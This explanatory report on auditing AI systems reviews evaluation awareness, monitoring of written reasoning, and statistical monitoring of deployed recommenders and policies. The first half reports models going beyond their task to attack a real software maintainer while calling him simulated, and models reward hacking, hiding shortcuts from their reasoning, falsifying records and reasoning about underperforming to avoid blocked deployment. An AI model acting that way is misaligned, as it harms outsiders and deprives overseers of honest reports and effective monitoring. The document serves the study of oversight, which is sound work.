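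Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can count how often the models mention a test in it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI tracked these mentions during part of the training of o3, a 2025 model. During reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests. Reasoning about how tasks are graded can help a model earn reward, which may be why such reasoning increased without any training on alignment tests.

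These counts probably miss some cases. The model came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it, which researchers noticed only through extensive manual review. OpenAI also confirmed reasoning about oversight in real use, in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. The rate was highest in scenarios on topics such as resisting shutdown, where auditors most need to know how the model would behave.

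A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that Google's Gemini sometimes took more undesired actions when its reasoning described the setting as contrived. In those cases, it typically treated the task as a puzzle with an unconventional solution, or as a simulation without consequences. A test can therefore overestimate or underestimate misconduct in deployment, so an auditor cannot correct for awareness by adding a fixed margin.

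### An incident that suspicion does not explain

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 engaged in serious misconduct during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its task was a hacking exercise on a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. It tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

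In its reasoning, the model had described the people it targeted as simulated. If that mistake caused the attack, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the episode with simulated tools and no internet access. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model continued from, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

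With about four factual additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. The ban worked far better than the facts, although with only 25 runs, the true attack rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

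Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on how the question is worded. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5 and two other Claude models. One possible explanation is that Mythos 5's alignment training carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

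Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, but a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. All the invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the task continue. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured completing tasks, but they could not confirm this without access to the training process.

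To see whether the incident was a one-off, the researchers ran eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and each of the others in 8% or fewer. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified one in 45% of its answers. Measurements of awareness therefore depend heavily on the method, since the question itself may prompt the suspicion.

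Low attack rates were harder to interpret. Later Claude models attacked in at most 1% of runs, but they also recognised the alignment test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not attribute the decline to better alignment. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but its reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles, so it might attempt delivery where those obstacles are smaller. GPT-6 Astra raised the opposite difficulty, because its reasoning in 89% of runs included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently on the real internet.

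Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model concludes in its reasoning that the setting is a simulation. The July incident is a good argument for this, because the model was wrong to conclude that. Good behaviour by a model that has recognised an alignment test deserves less weight.

### Making tests more realistic

One response is to remove the signs that a system is being tested. Deployment simulation does this for chatbots by using real conversations, but testing agents requires whole environments. AISI's July test used the real internet, which made it more realistic but also allowed the misconduct to reach outsiders. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. The simulated replacements are much safer, but GPT-6 Astra usually identified their tool results as fabricated.

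Auditors can also measure how much a sign matters by changing only that sign, as Järviniemi and colleagues did with the facts about the maintainer. In one version of an OpenAI test, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, scoring below the same threshold would block it. Over training, reasoning about evaluation increased significantly only in the first version, which gave the model an incentive to underperform. Both versions were tests, so the increase depended on the incentive.

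Such comparisons cover only the signs of a test the auditor thought to vary. If an agent cheats in 4% of runs both with and without a suspicious file name, the file name probably has little effect, but the agent may be reacting to another sign.

### Looking beyond behaviour

Santos-Grueiro argues that distinguishing equivalent policies requires evidence other than inputs and outputs. Training records are one source of such evidence. An auditor who knew that OpenAI had just added users' votes to GPT-4o's reward would have had a reason to look for flattery. But the records describe what training encouraged, and the policy may have learned something else.

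Auditors can also study a trained network's internal activity by trying to translate it into readable concepts, or by altering it and observing the effect. But Santos-Grueiro notes that nobody has yet established that particular internal features correspond to robust alignment rather than to a superficial rule that works during tests. The practical value of these tools depends on whether they help an auditor find something that ordinary conversation with the system misses.

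Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the *AuditBench* benchmark from versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from sample conversations that demonstrated it, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained each version, by a weaker or a stronger method, not to admit the behaviour when asked. Training one version for each combination gave 56 models.

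The investigator was a language-model agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could converse with the target and use one additional tool, and it ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool, so each rate below is based on 896 runs.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
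| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Target continues plain text, from many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's messages, from many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Target's replies start with chosen words, from many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques, without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from the testing tool Petri | 30.9% |
| Internal activity shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

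The best tools used another model to generate many varied prompts and returned all the results to the investigator, without looking inside the network. Without that help, the same techniques were no better than conversation, partly because the investigator underused them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the investigator never used it.

Some tools made investigations worse by producing false leads. Shifting a model's internal activity towards honesty often led it to claim faults it did not have, which the investigator then pursued. Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between a tool's usefulness in isolation and its usefulness to an investigator the *tool-to-agent gap*. In one case, a tool that reads internal features pointed clearly to programming tests, but the investigator still failed to guess that the model was writing fixed answers to pass them.

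How a model was trained affected the investigator's success as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker protection against confession, and in 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger protection. With plain-text continuation, it succeeded in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models, which implies about 31% on demonstration-trained models. Tools that used internal activity raised average success on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by more than three points on models with the stronger protection.

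One behaviour resembled the conditional policy in the lava example. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Conversation with the model rarely exposed this, and none of the tools for examining its internals helped. But when the model had to write users' messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This clue let the investigator identify the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the weaker protection. Santos-Grueiro's theorem does not rule out this success, because it concerns policies that behave identically throughout one protocol, and the investigator had found a protocol in which they behaved differently.

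These success rates are still too low for a failed search to be reassuring. If the probability of a hidden behaviour is 50% before the search, the calculation used for failure searches in simulation shows that finding nothing lowers it to 30% at the best tool's success rate of 58%, and only to 44% at the 22.2% success rate for the hardest group. In a real audit, someone would also have to check all ten guesses without knowing whether any was right.

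### Do implanted behaviours resemble real ones?

AuditBench can score an investigation because its creators trained the behaviour into the model and so know the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the task too easy. Narrow additional training changes a small and readable part of a network, while a fault that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse. An ordinary model also has not been trained on invented documents about its fault, so prompting it to continue a text cannot reproduce them.

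In other respects the benchmark may be too hard. Its models were specially trained not to confess, whereas users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days. Some of the implanted behaviours, including flattery, were easy to find through conversation alone.

Experiments with faults that arise during reinforcement learning avoid part of this problem. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that open models consistently learned to hack their rewards in vulnerable training environments. Some then behaved very badly in other tests, though not consistently across them. Under one training setting, models hacked the reward while their written reasoning described a genuine attempt at the problem. Nobody implanted these faults, but the researchers still chose environments where hacking was possible. Nobody knows which of these models best resembles the next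 commercial one, so success on only one kind is weak evidence that an auditing tool works. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on targets with many kinds of training.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Much of the evidence about awareness comes from a model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. For instance, the reasoning can show that an agent passed a programming test by exploiting a flaw in it, when the submitted code alone leaves this unclear. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes a metric for how well reasoning reveals behaviour, so that developers can track any decline.

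But written reasoning can mislead an auditor even when it conceals nothing. In the July incident, Mythos 5 stated its plan in its reasoning and gave bad reasons for thinking the plan acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's invalid reasoning would have justified its actions.

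Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning. The share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to Google's safety report, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with reward hacking also became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent.

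Together these figures show how badly a monitor could misjudge the change in shortcuts. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The reasoning included admissions of 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126. Counting only admissions would have shown a fall of about 10%, and counting suspicious words would have shown a fall of 61%, while the number of shortcuts rose by about a quarter.

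Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Google's example was a small run outside any production model, so the figures do not measure how often Gemini 4 Argon takes shortcuts silently. The effect may also be small in some cases. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability after similar accidents but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that after such training, misleading reasoning might lead auditors to mistake deliberate misconduct for an accident.

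Auditors should therefore ask whether any grader could see the model's written reasoning during training, including the training of earlier models whose outputs the developer reused. In the terms of a Reward Report, written reasoning is useful as an oversight metric only while the reward does not depend on it. If a model admits in its reasoning to taking a shortcut, that is strong evidence that it took one, but if it admits nothing, that is much weaker evidence that it did not.

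OpenAI met this ambiguity when it tested whether o3 would falsify records. Between the end of capabilities training and release, falsification and related misconduct fell from 95.2% of runs to 0.7%, and reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

For shortcuts, an auditor can at least estimate how many go unmentioned in a system's reasoning. On tasks with planted loopholes, like Efroni's, the auditor can count how many of the detected shortcuts the system mentions. If it mentions 64 out of 100, a monitor that relies on admissions misses more than a third of the shortcuts of that kind.

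## Effects that arise because the system is deployed

If a model takes a shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning, a better test could still catch this before release. Other effects begin only when people use the system. Users tire of what it shows them or leave, and the people who supply its content change what they make.

Suppose a news app shows sensational items, which draw clicks 10% of the time, and ordinary ones, which draw 8%. Each week of steady exposure cuts the click rate on sensational items by 5%, so after $k$ weeks it is $10\%\times0.95^k$. A policy of showing only sensational items starts with the higher click rate, but after five weeks its rate is about 7.7%, below the 8% for ordinary items. Its running total of clicks stays ahead through the tenth week, but its click rate over a year averages only 3.6%. The sensational policy would therefore look better in a two-week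 test, and also in a comparison of total clicks after two months.

### What old records leave out

The app's old policy showed sensational items only occasionally, and their recorded click rate was 10%. With a million such showings, the margin of error would be 0.06 percentage points at 95% confidence. More records would shrink that margin but would not move the estimate towards 7.7%, because hardly anyone in the records had five weeks of exposure.

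How serious this is depends on whether individual readers change or the app's reputation does. If each reader tires separately, past exposure is part of that reader's state, and the problem is the usual one of overlap. If the old policy gave each reader a sensational week one time in ten, at random, then one reader in 100,000 had five such weeks in a row, and ten million readers would supply about 100 useful histories. But the rate might fall because the whole app becomes known for clickbait. No reader's history contains that effect, because the app never had that reputation. All ten million readers shared the same environment, so they provide only one observation of how the environment responds to a policy.

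A standard off-policy estimate is a valid forecast only if the environment stays the same, as *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) points out. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) uses records from several successive policies to estimate how a policy's performance changes from one episode to the next, depending on which policy was running, and extrapolates from those changes. The method still needs overlap with every earlier policy, so it would be of little use to an app that had never shown many sensational items.

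### The value of a policy in the world it creates

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem a mathematical form. Deploying a policy $\pi$ produces an environment $M(\pi)$ with its own rewards and transition probabilities. Write $V(\pi,M)$ for the value of running $\pi$ in environment $M$. An auditor wants $V(\pi,M(\pi))$, but the records come from the old policy $\pi_0$ in $M(\pi_0)$. The gain from switching policies splits into two parts:

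$$\left[V(\pi,M(\pi_0))-V(\pi_0,M(\pi_0))\right]+\left[V(\pi,M(\pi))-V(\pi,M(\pi_0))\right].$$

Auditors can estimate the left-hand bracket from old records if there is enough overlap. The right-hand bracket is the performative effect. In the news app after five weeks, the left-hand bracket is about +2 percentage points and the right-hand bracket about −2.3, so the total effect is about −0.3 and a correct estimate of the left-hand bracket alone has the wrong sign.

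Two kinds of policy matter in this setting. A *performatively optimal* policy has the highest value in the environment it creates. A *performatively stable* policy is the best response to the environment it creates, so retraining on its own records gives no reason to change it. Mandal and colleagues show with a tiny example that these can differ. There is one state and two actions, and $\theta$ is the share of the time the policy chooses action $a$. Action $a$ earns $\tfrac12-\epsilon\theta$ and action $b$ earns $\tfrac12+\epsilon\theta$, so the average reward is

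$$\tfrac12+\epsilon(\theta-2\theta^2).$$

When $\epsilon=0.2$, the best policy chooses $a$ a quarter of the time and earns 0.525. In its records, $a$ earns 0.45 and $b$ earns 0.55, so an accurate off-policy evaluation would estimate that always choosing $b$ earns 0.55. Once the designers switch to always choosing $b$, $\theta$ is zero and the reward is 0.5. Both actions now earn the same, so the new records give the designers no reason to switch back, and the inferior policy is stable even though the optimal one was not.

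A system that has settled down after repeated retraining may therefore be in a worse position than one nobody has tried. Even settling down takes strong conditions. The proof by Mandal and colleagues requires that the environment respond in proportion: a small change in behaviour may cause only a small change in rewards ($\varepsilon_r$ times as large at most) and in transitions ($\varepsilon_p$ times). It also adds a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for concentrating on a few states and actions. With $S$ states, retraining converges if

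$$\lambda>\frac{12\,S^{3/2}(2\varepsilon_r+5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

With ten states, $\gamma=0.9$ and both sensitivities at 0.01, the theorem requires $\lambda$ to exceed about two million. If each reward is at most 1, the discounted total is at most 10, so the penalty far outweighs the reward the system is supposed to maximise. Retraining may well converge with a far smaller penalty, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

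Finding the optimal policy, the one that performs best in the environment its own deployment produces, is harder. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give the first method proved to find it in polynomial time. The proof assumes that the environment responds smoothly to changes in policy, that every policy visits every state often enough, and that the regularization penalty outweighs the environment's response. The method estimates how to improve the policy by comparing the values of slightly different policies, each measured in the environment that results from deploying it. On a live platform, that would mean releasing each variant and waiting for people to adjust.

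Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, drops the requirement that the environment respond proportionally by letting the system draw a policy at random from a mixture for each episode. A *locally* stable mixture always exists, even if the environment responds in sudden jumps. Local stability means that no alternative looks better when one weights situations by how often the deployed policies already meet them. *Global* stability also counts the situations the alternative would lead to, and some environments have no globally stable mixture. If deployment can change transition probabilities by at most $\epsilon_P$, Mandal's algorithm gets within a multiple of $\gamma\epsilon_P/(1-\gamma)^3$ of global stability, and no algorithm that learns from sampled runs can guarantee better than a multiple of $\gamma\epsilon_P/(1-\gamma)$. The analysis assumes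 that the environment reacts to the policy drawn for each episode, so it does not cover newspaper editors, who would react to the overall mixture.

All these guarantees except local stability depend on how strongly the environment responds. An auditor cannot determine that from records of one policy, and has to get it from a model of the users, from experiments, or from earlier releases.

### Forecasting how users will change

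Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried the first route in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. An *induced preference shift* is a change in what users want that results from what the system shows them. Their method trains a neural network on past recommendations and choices to estimate the user's current preferences at each step. An assumed formula then predicts choices from those preferences, with users likelier to pick items they value more. To forecast the effect of a new policy, the researchers let it recommend items, then sample a simulated choice, add that choice to the history, and repeat.

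Nobody can observe real people's preferences directly, so the method was tested on simulated users whose preferences were known. The users' choices were less random in some regions of preference space, so a recommender could get more engagement from users there. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning moved users' preferences towards one such region. It got more engagement than a short-sighted recommender, 7.49 against 5.71. But its recommendations scored −0.08 when judged by users' initial preferences, against 1.99 for the short-sighted recommender's.

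The researchers calculated a score by combining engagement under users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. They also trained recommenders to maximise this score, which penalises changing users' preferences. The table compares true scores with those the method estimated from recorded behaviour.

| Recommender trained by reinforcement learning | Engagement | True score | Estimated score |
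|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the users, no penalty | 7.49 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained on the users, penalty | 5.28 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Trained in the learned model, no penalty | 6.40 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained in the learned model, penalty | 5.48 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The estimates separate the penalised recommenders from the others, which is what an auditor would most want. But they overstate the scores of the two that moved users furthest, which are the policies an audit exists to catch, and more than double the score of the one trained inside the learned model. The test was favourable in other ways too, because the researchers knew the general form of the choice formula (though results held up when they got it somewhat wrong) and had records from a mixture of policies. With real users, an auditor could check predicted choices but not predicted preferences. Treating random recommendations as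 a neutral baseline is also debatable, since people left alone would not develop their tastes by watching random videos.

Other simulations start from real consumption data. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, used Amazon purchases by 1,021 people and listening records of 366 Last.fm users to simulate two years of choices with eight recommenders, each retrained at the end of every month. They varied the *adoption rate*, which is how often users followed a recommendation instead of choosing for themselves. Individual diversity, measured by how evenly people spread their consumption over the items they had used, fell month after month at every adoption rate.

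Simulated users' tastes narrowed even when they ignored the recommender, perhaps because the model draws 40% of the options for independent choices from a user's own past favourites and another 40% from whatever is popular. Showing that a recommender narrows tastes therefore requires a comparison with no recommender. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who followed recommendations more often had more even consumption. However, evenness is an odd measure of diversity, since someone who listens equally to two artists gets a perfect score. The evidence of harm is stronger for users as a group. On the Amazon data, one recommender raised the concentration of purchases on popular items from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, on a scale where 0 means that all items sell equally.

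### Bad data and missing worlds

Most published research on recommenders does not even simulate feedback. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, cite a review in which more than 70% of studies relied on offline evaluation. In this kind of evaluation, researchers usually hide some of the items each user chose and check whether the recommender would have suggested them. Suggesting an item the user never saw counts against the recommender, even if the user would have loved it.

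In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) measured how much this matters by ranking about a hundred versions of standard recommenders with the usual procedure, then again with much fuller data on what people liked. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For films, where 51 people had judged many extra titles, the best evaluation design reached $\tau=0.43$, which means agreement on about 71% of pairs. For short videos, they had 1,411 people's reactions to almost all of 3,327 videos. There, $\tau$ ranged from −0.17 to −0.59 across the designs, which is worse than the 0 expected from a random ranking.

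The reversal may be partly due to that dataset, in which the order of events was lost and the researchers had to treat viewing time as a rating. But no choice of candidate items, list length or threshold corrected the offline ranking, so an auditor can't assume that a standard offline ranking is even roughly right.

Better data would correct this kind of error. A platform can show some items at random, ask people about items they didn't choose, and record the probability of each recommendation. But even a complete table of what everyone likes today would not show what they would like next year under a different recommender. Parajuli and colleagues similarly say that even ideal offline data may miss feedback loops, long-term satisfaction and the effects of the interface. For the news app, a full survey of readers would confirm the 10% click rate but not show its decline.

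### What experiments on users add

An A/B test removes confounding through random assignment, and it can capture user reactions that no model predicted. But tests are usually small and short, so they may miss effects that appear only in larger or longer deployments. In OpenAI's test of GPT-4o, for instance, users liked the flattering version.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts, most of them from 15 online platforms, know about the problem of test duration. Typical tests last between three days and three months. The experts mostly thought that long-run effects rarely have the opposite sign from short-run effects. At Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. That is reassuring about ordinary changes, but two months is not very long, and companies tend to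 stop tests with large effects early.

The exceptions mostly concern content quality, much as in the news example. Facebook removed some quality controls, mainly those against clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements, from the ranking shown to a random group of users. After one month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos and lost 0.5% of watch time after three weeks, but by three months watch time had risen above that of a comparison group. When Facebook sent only relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but was higher than in the control group a year later. In all three cases, a decision based on the first month's activity would have been wrong.

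Early results can show the right direction of an effect but the wrong size. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. A badge on Pinterest's app raised daily use by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. Statistical methods that let a company monitor results continuously don't solve this problem. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) presents one such method and lists among its limitations that a policy's value must stay constant, which novelty or fatigue can prevent. If applied to the news app, the method could end the trial in the first week and select the wrong policy at a high confidence level.

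A short test also measures a new policy on the existing mix of users, which the policy may change over time. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) analyses this effect. In a made-up example, 1,000 casual users join an app each month and half of the casual users leave, so their number settles at 2,000. Each month 100 devoted users also join and 2% of the devoted users leave, so their number settles at 5,000. A new algorithm lowers the monthly loss of casual users to 45% but raises the loss of devoted users to 2.4%. In the first month 1,020 people leave instead of 1,100, so the test looks like a success, but in the long run the app has about 6,390 users instead of 7,000.

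### When the two groups affect each other

A/B tests assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's result. Suppose two groups of holiday flats have 100 bookings each, and the platform raises its fee for one group. Ten guests leave those flats, and four of them book in the other group. The test shows 90 bookings against 104, a loss of 14. If the fee rose for every flat, those four guests would have no cheaper flat to move to and might stay. The true loss would then be six per 100 bookings.

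*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020) describes a large field experiment in which Airbnb measured this bias. The researchers grouped listings that the same guests tended to view into clusters. In a quarter of the clusters they assigned fees listing by listing, and in the rest they gave all the listings in a cluster the same treatment. Comparing the two designs, they attributed 32.6% of the drop in bookings in the listing-by-listing test to interference. This is a lower bound, since guests can also switch between clusters.

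Learning systems can interfere through their data as well. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, examined a test, randomised by country, of an algorithm that promoted recent content. Control countries whose viewing had overlapped more with that of the treated countries also engaged more with the promoted content. The likely reason is that both algorithms trained on the same pool of data, so the old one learned from what the new one had tried. In their simplified model, the outcome for user $i$, who has algorithm $a_i$, is

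$$Y_i=q(a_i)+c(a_i)\,N+\sum_j s_{ij}\,g(a_i,a_j).$$

Here $q$ is the algorithm's basic quality, $N$ is the number of items it can recommend, $c$ is the benefit of each extra item, $s_{ij}$ is how much user $j$'s data inform user $i$'s recommendations, and $g$ is the benefit of data collected under $j$'s algorithm. After a full release, all the data would be collected under the new algorithm. If the company tests it on 1% of users and trains both algorithms on everyone's data, 99% of those users still have the old algorithm. The company can instead train each algorithm only on its own group's data, but the new one then has a hundredth of the usual data and may perform badly for that reason. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that isolating the groups completely is often infeasible.

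Effects on producers are harder to test for, because editors will ignore a test on 1% of readers. If a larger test does change their headlines, readers in both groups see the new ones. The difference between the groups can then be zero even if the news as a whole gets worse.

### Remedies and what they cost

*Long holdouts* keep a random group of users on the old version for months or years, as Facebook did in reverse with its quality controls. They are the most direct way to measure slow changes in individual users. The company has to maintain two versions, and one group gets the worse service throughout. Over two years engineers will also change many other features, so the final comparison may reflect all of those changes together. Users in the holdout see content from the same pool as everyone else, so comparing the groups doesn't show how producers responded to the new version.

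Companies therefore try to predict long-run results from *surrogates*, early measures such as return visits in the first week. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) develops a version of this method for changes that stay in place after the test. Surrogates need checking against real long-run experiments. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, predictions from non-experimental data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Teams can also game surrogates. One expert whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted gave the example of a team that learns that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and starts sending a notification every seven days.

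*Randomising whole communities*, such as cities, countries or clusters of similar listings, keeps most interactions inside one group. It can even capture producers' responses if the producers are local. The cost is statistical power, because people in one community resemble each other. With $m$ people per community and a correlation of $\rho$ between their outcomes, the sample is worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

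independent people. A million users in 100 cities, with a correlation of just 0.01, count as about 9,900. Airbnb ran into this in a second experiment, on suggested prices. The best estimate was that interference accounted for 54% of the measured effect, but the data could not rule out that it accounted for none.

*Staged release* extends the system to, say, 1%, 10%, 50% and then all users, with a check at each stage. If the measured benefit per user shrinks as the share grows, this suggests effects that appear only at scale. But the share and the date change together, so an auditor can mistake a seasonal dip for an effect of scale unless regions move through the stages at different times. The stages also have to last long enough for the effect to show. With four stages of one week each, the news app's earliest readers would still be clicking on 8.6% of sensational items in the fourth week,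 and the policy would pass every check. After the last stage, there is no untreated group left for comparison.

*User simulators* cost least per trial and can explore policies too risky to release. To check whether a simulator can be trusted, auditors can fit it to data from before a past policy change, record its forecast of what followed, and compare that forecast with what happened. The forecast should at least be more accurate than assuming that nothing will change, a standard that OpenAI's deployment simulation did not clearly meet for rates of misbehaviour. Each comparison uses up a real release, and a platform may have only a few that resemble the one it is planning. A simulator that correctly predicted what happened when the news app went from 5% to 10% sensational items could still be badly wrong about what would happen at 100%.

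## Monitoring and auditing a system in use

An audit has to continue after release because no one can predict with certainty how people will respond to a system at full scale. The auditor can then observe outcomes from real users, but some of those users may be harmed while the evidence accumulates. Someone therefore has to decide before release what to record, what to monitor and which results will require stopping the system.

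### What to record and watch

For each decision, an auditor needs to know what the system observed, what it did, which version of the policy was running and what happened next. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, also saved the probability of each action, the random seeds, every code change and the raw measurements behind the reward. Engineers can't always reconstruct these later. Importance sampling divides by the action probabilities, so if the system took an action with probability 0.2 and an auditor later guesses 0.4, every such record gets half the weight it should.

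Inputs and actions are available immediately, so a hospital could see on the first day that a policy withholds a drug from 30% of patients when tests had suggested 10%. Outcomes, including the oversight metrics that the reward leaves out, can take months to appear. Missing data should trigger an alarm, because a policy that receives an empty reading may still produce an action.

Suppose a new policy raises the share of patients who have a serious complication within 90 days from 5% to 8%, and a group of hospitals treats 100 patients a week. The first complete results arrive after 13 weeks. By then 1,300 patients have started treatment, and about 39 of them have had or will have a complication because of the new policy. If the hospitals retrain the policy every week, these results describe version 1 when version 14 is already in use. Dividing all complications so far by the total number of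 patients would hide the problem for longer, because recent patients have not had time to develop complications. The auditor should compare complication rates at the same number of days after treatment.

### Alarms that go off for no reason

Watching many quantities produces false alarms. A monitor that tests 20 independent quantities every day at the 5% level has a 64% chance of raising at least one alarm on a day when nothing is wrong. Repeatedly testing one growing dataset has a similar effect. Ten evenly spaced tests at the 5% level have about a 19% chance of producing a false alarm, and that chance approaches 100% as testing continues.

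Sequential tests avoid this by allowing for every future check in advance. Let $p_0$ be the highest acceptable failure rate and $p_1$ a rate that should trigger an alarm. After $n$ decisions, of which $k$ failed, the monitor calculates

$$W_n=\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k}.$$

With $p_0=1\%$ and $p_1=2\%$, each failure doubles $W$ and each success reduces it by about 1%. If the true rate is 1% or less, $W$ does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks it. The alarm takes roughly 800 decisions to sound if the true rate is 2%, and about 130 if it is 5%.

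This guarantee makes the monitor slow to detect a decline in a system that works well at first. After 10,000 decisions at a 1% failure rate, $W$ is typically so small that a later rise to 2% would take nearly 9,000 further decisions to detect. The monitor can stay responsive by resetting $W$ to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but then false alarms will eventually happen, and the auditor has to choose how many are tolerable.

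Each alarm also needs a planned response. One serious injury may justify an immediate pause, while a small rise in complaints may justify only an investigation. A *rollback* to the previous version works only if that version still runs on today's inputs, and does not reverse changes in users' habits. If the faulty version's records stay in the training data, the system may relearn the fault at the next retraining.

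### When a retrained policy needs a new audit

An auditor can check how much of an old audit still applies by running the old and new policies on the same recorded situations and counting how often they choose differently. If they disagree on a fraction $\epsilon$ of decisions, their runs can stay identical until the first disagreement, so the chance that a run of $H$ decisions differs at all is at most $H\epsilon$. Suppose an audit showed that the old policy fails in at most 0.1% of runs. If the new policy disagrees with it on 0.1% of decisions and a run has 14 decisions, the new failure rate could be as high as 1.5%, which is 15 times the old bound.

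The auditor can tighten the bound by examining the disagreements, which may be harmless. Relying on old records does not work for a new group of users or newly available actions, because the records contain neither. A changed reward also calls for a new audit, since it alters what later retraining will favour.

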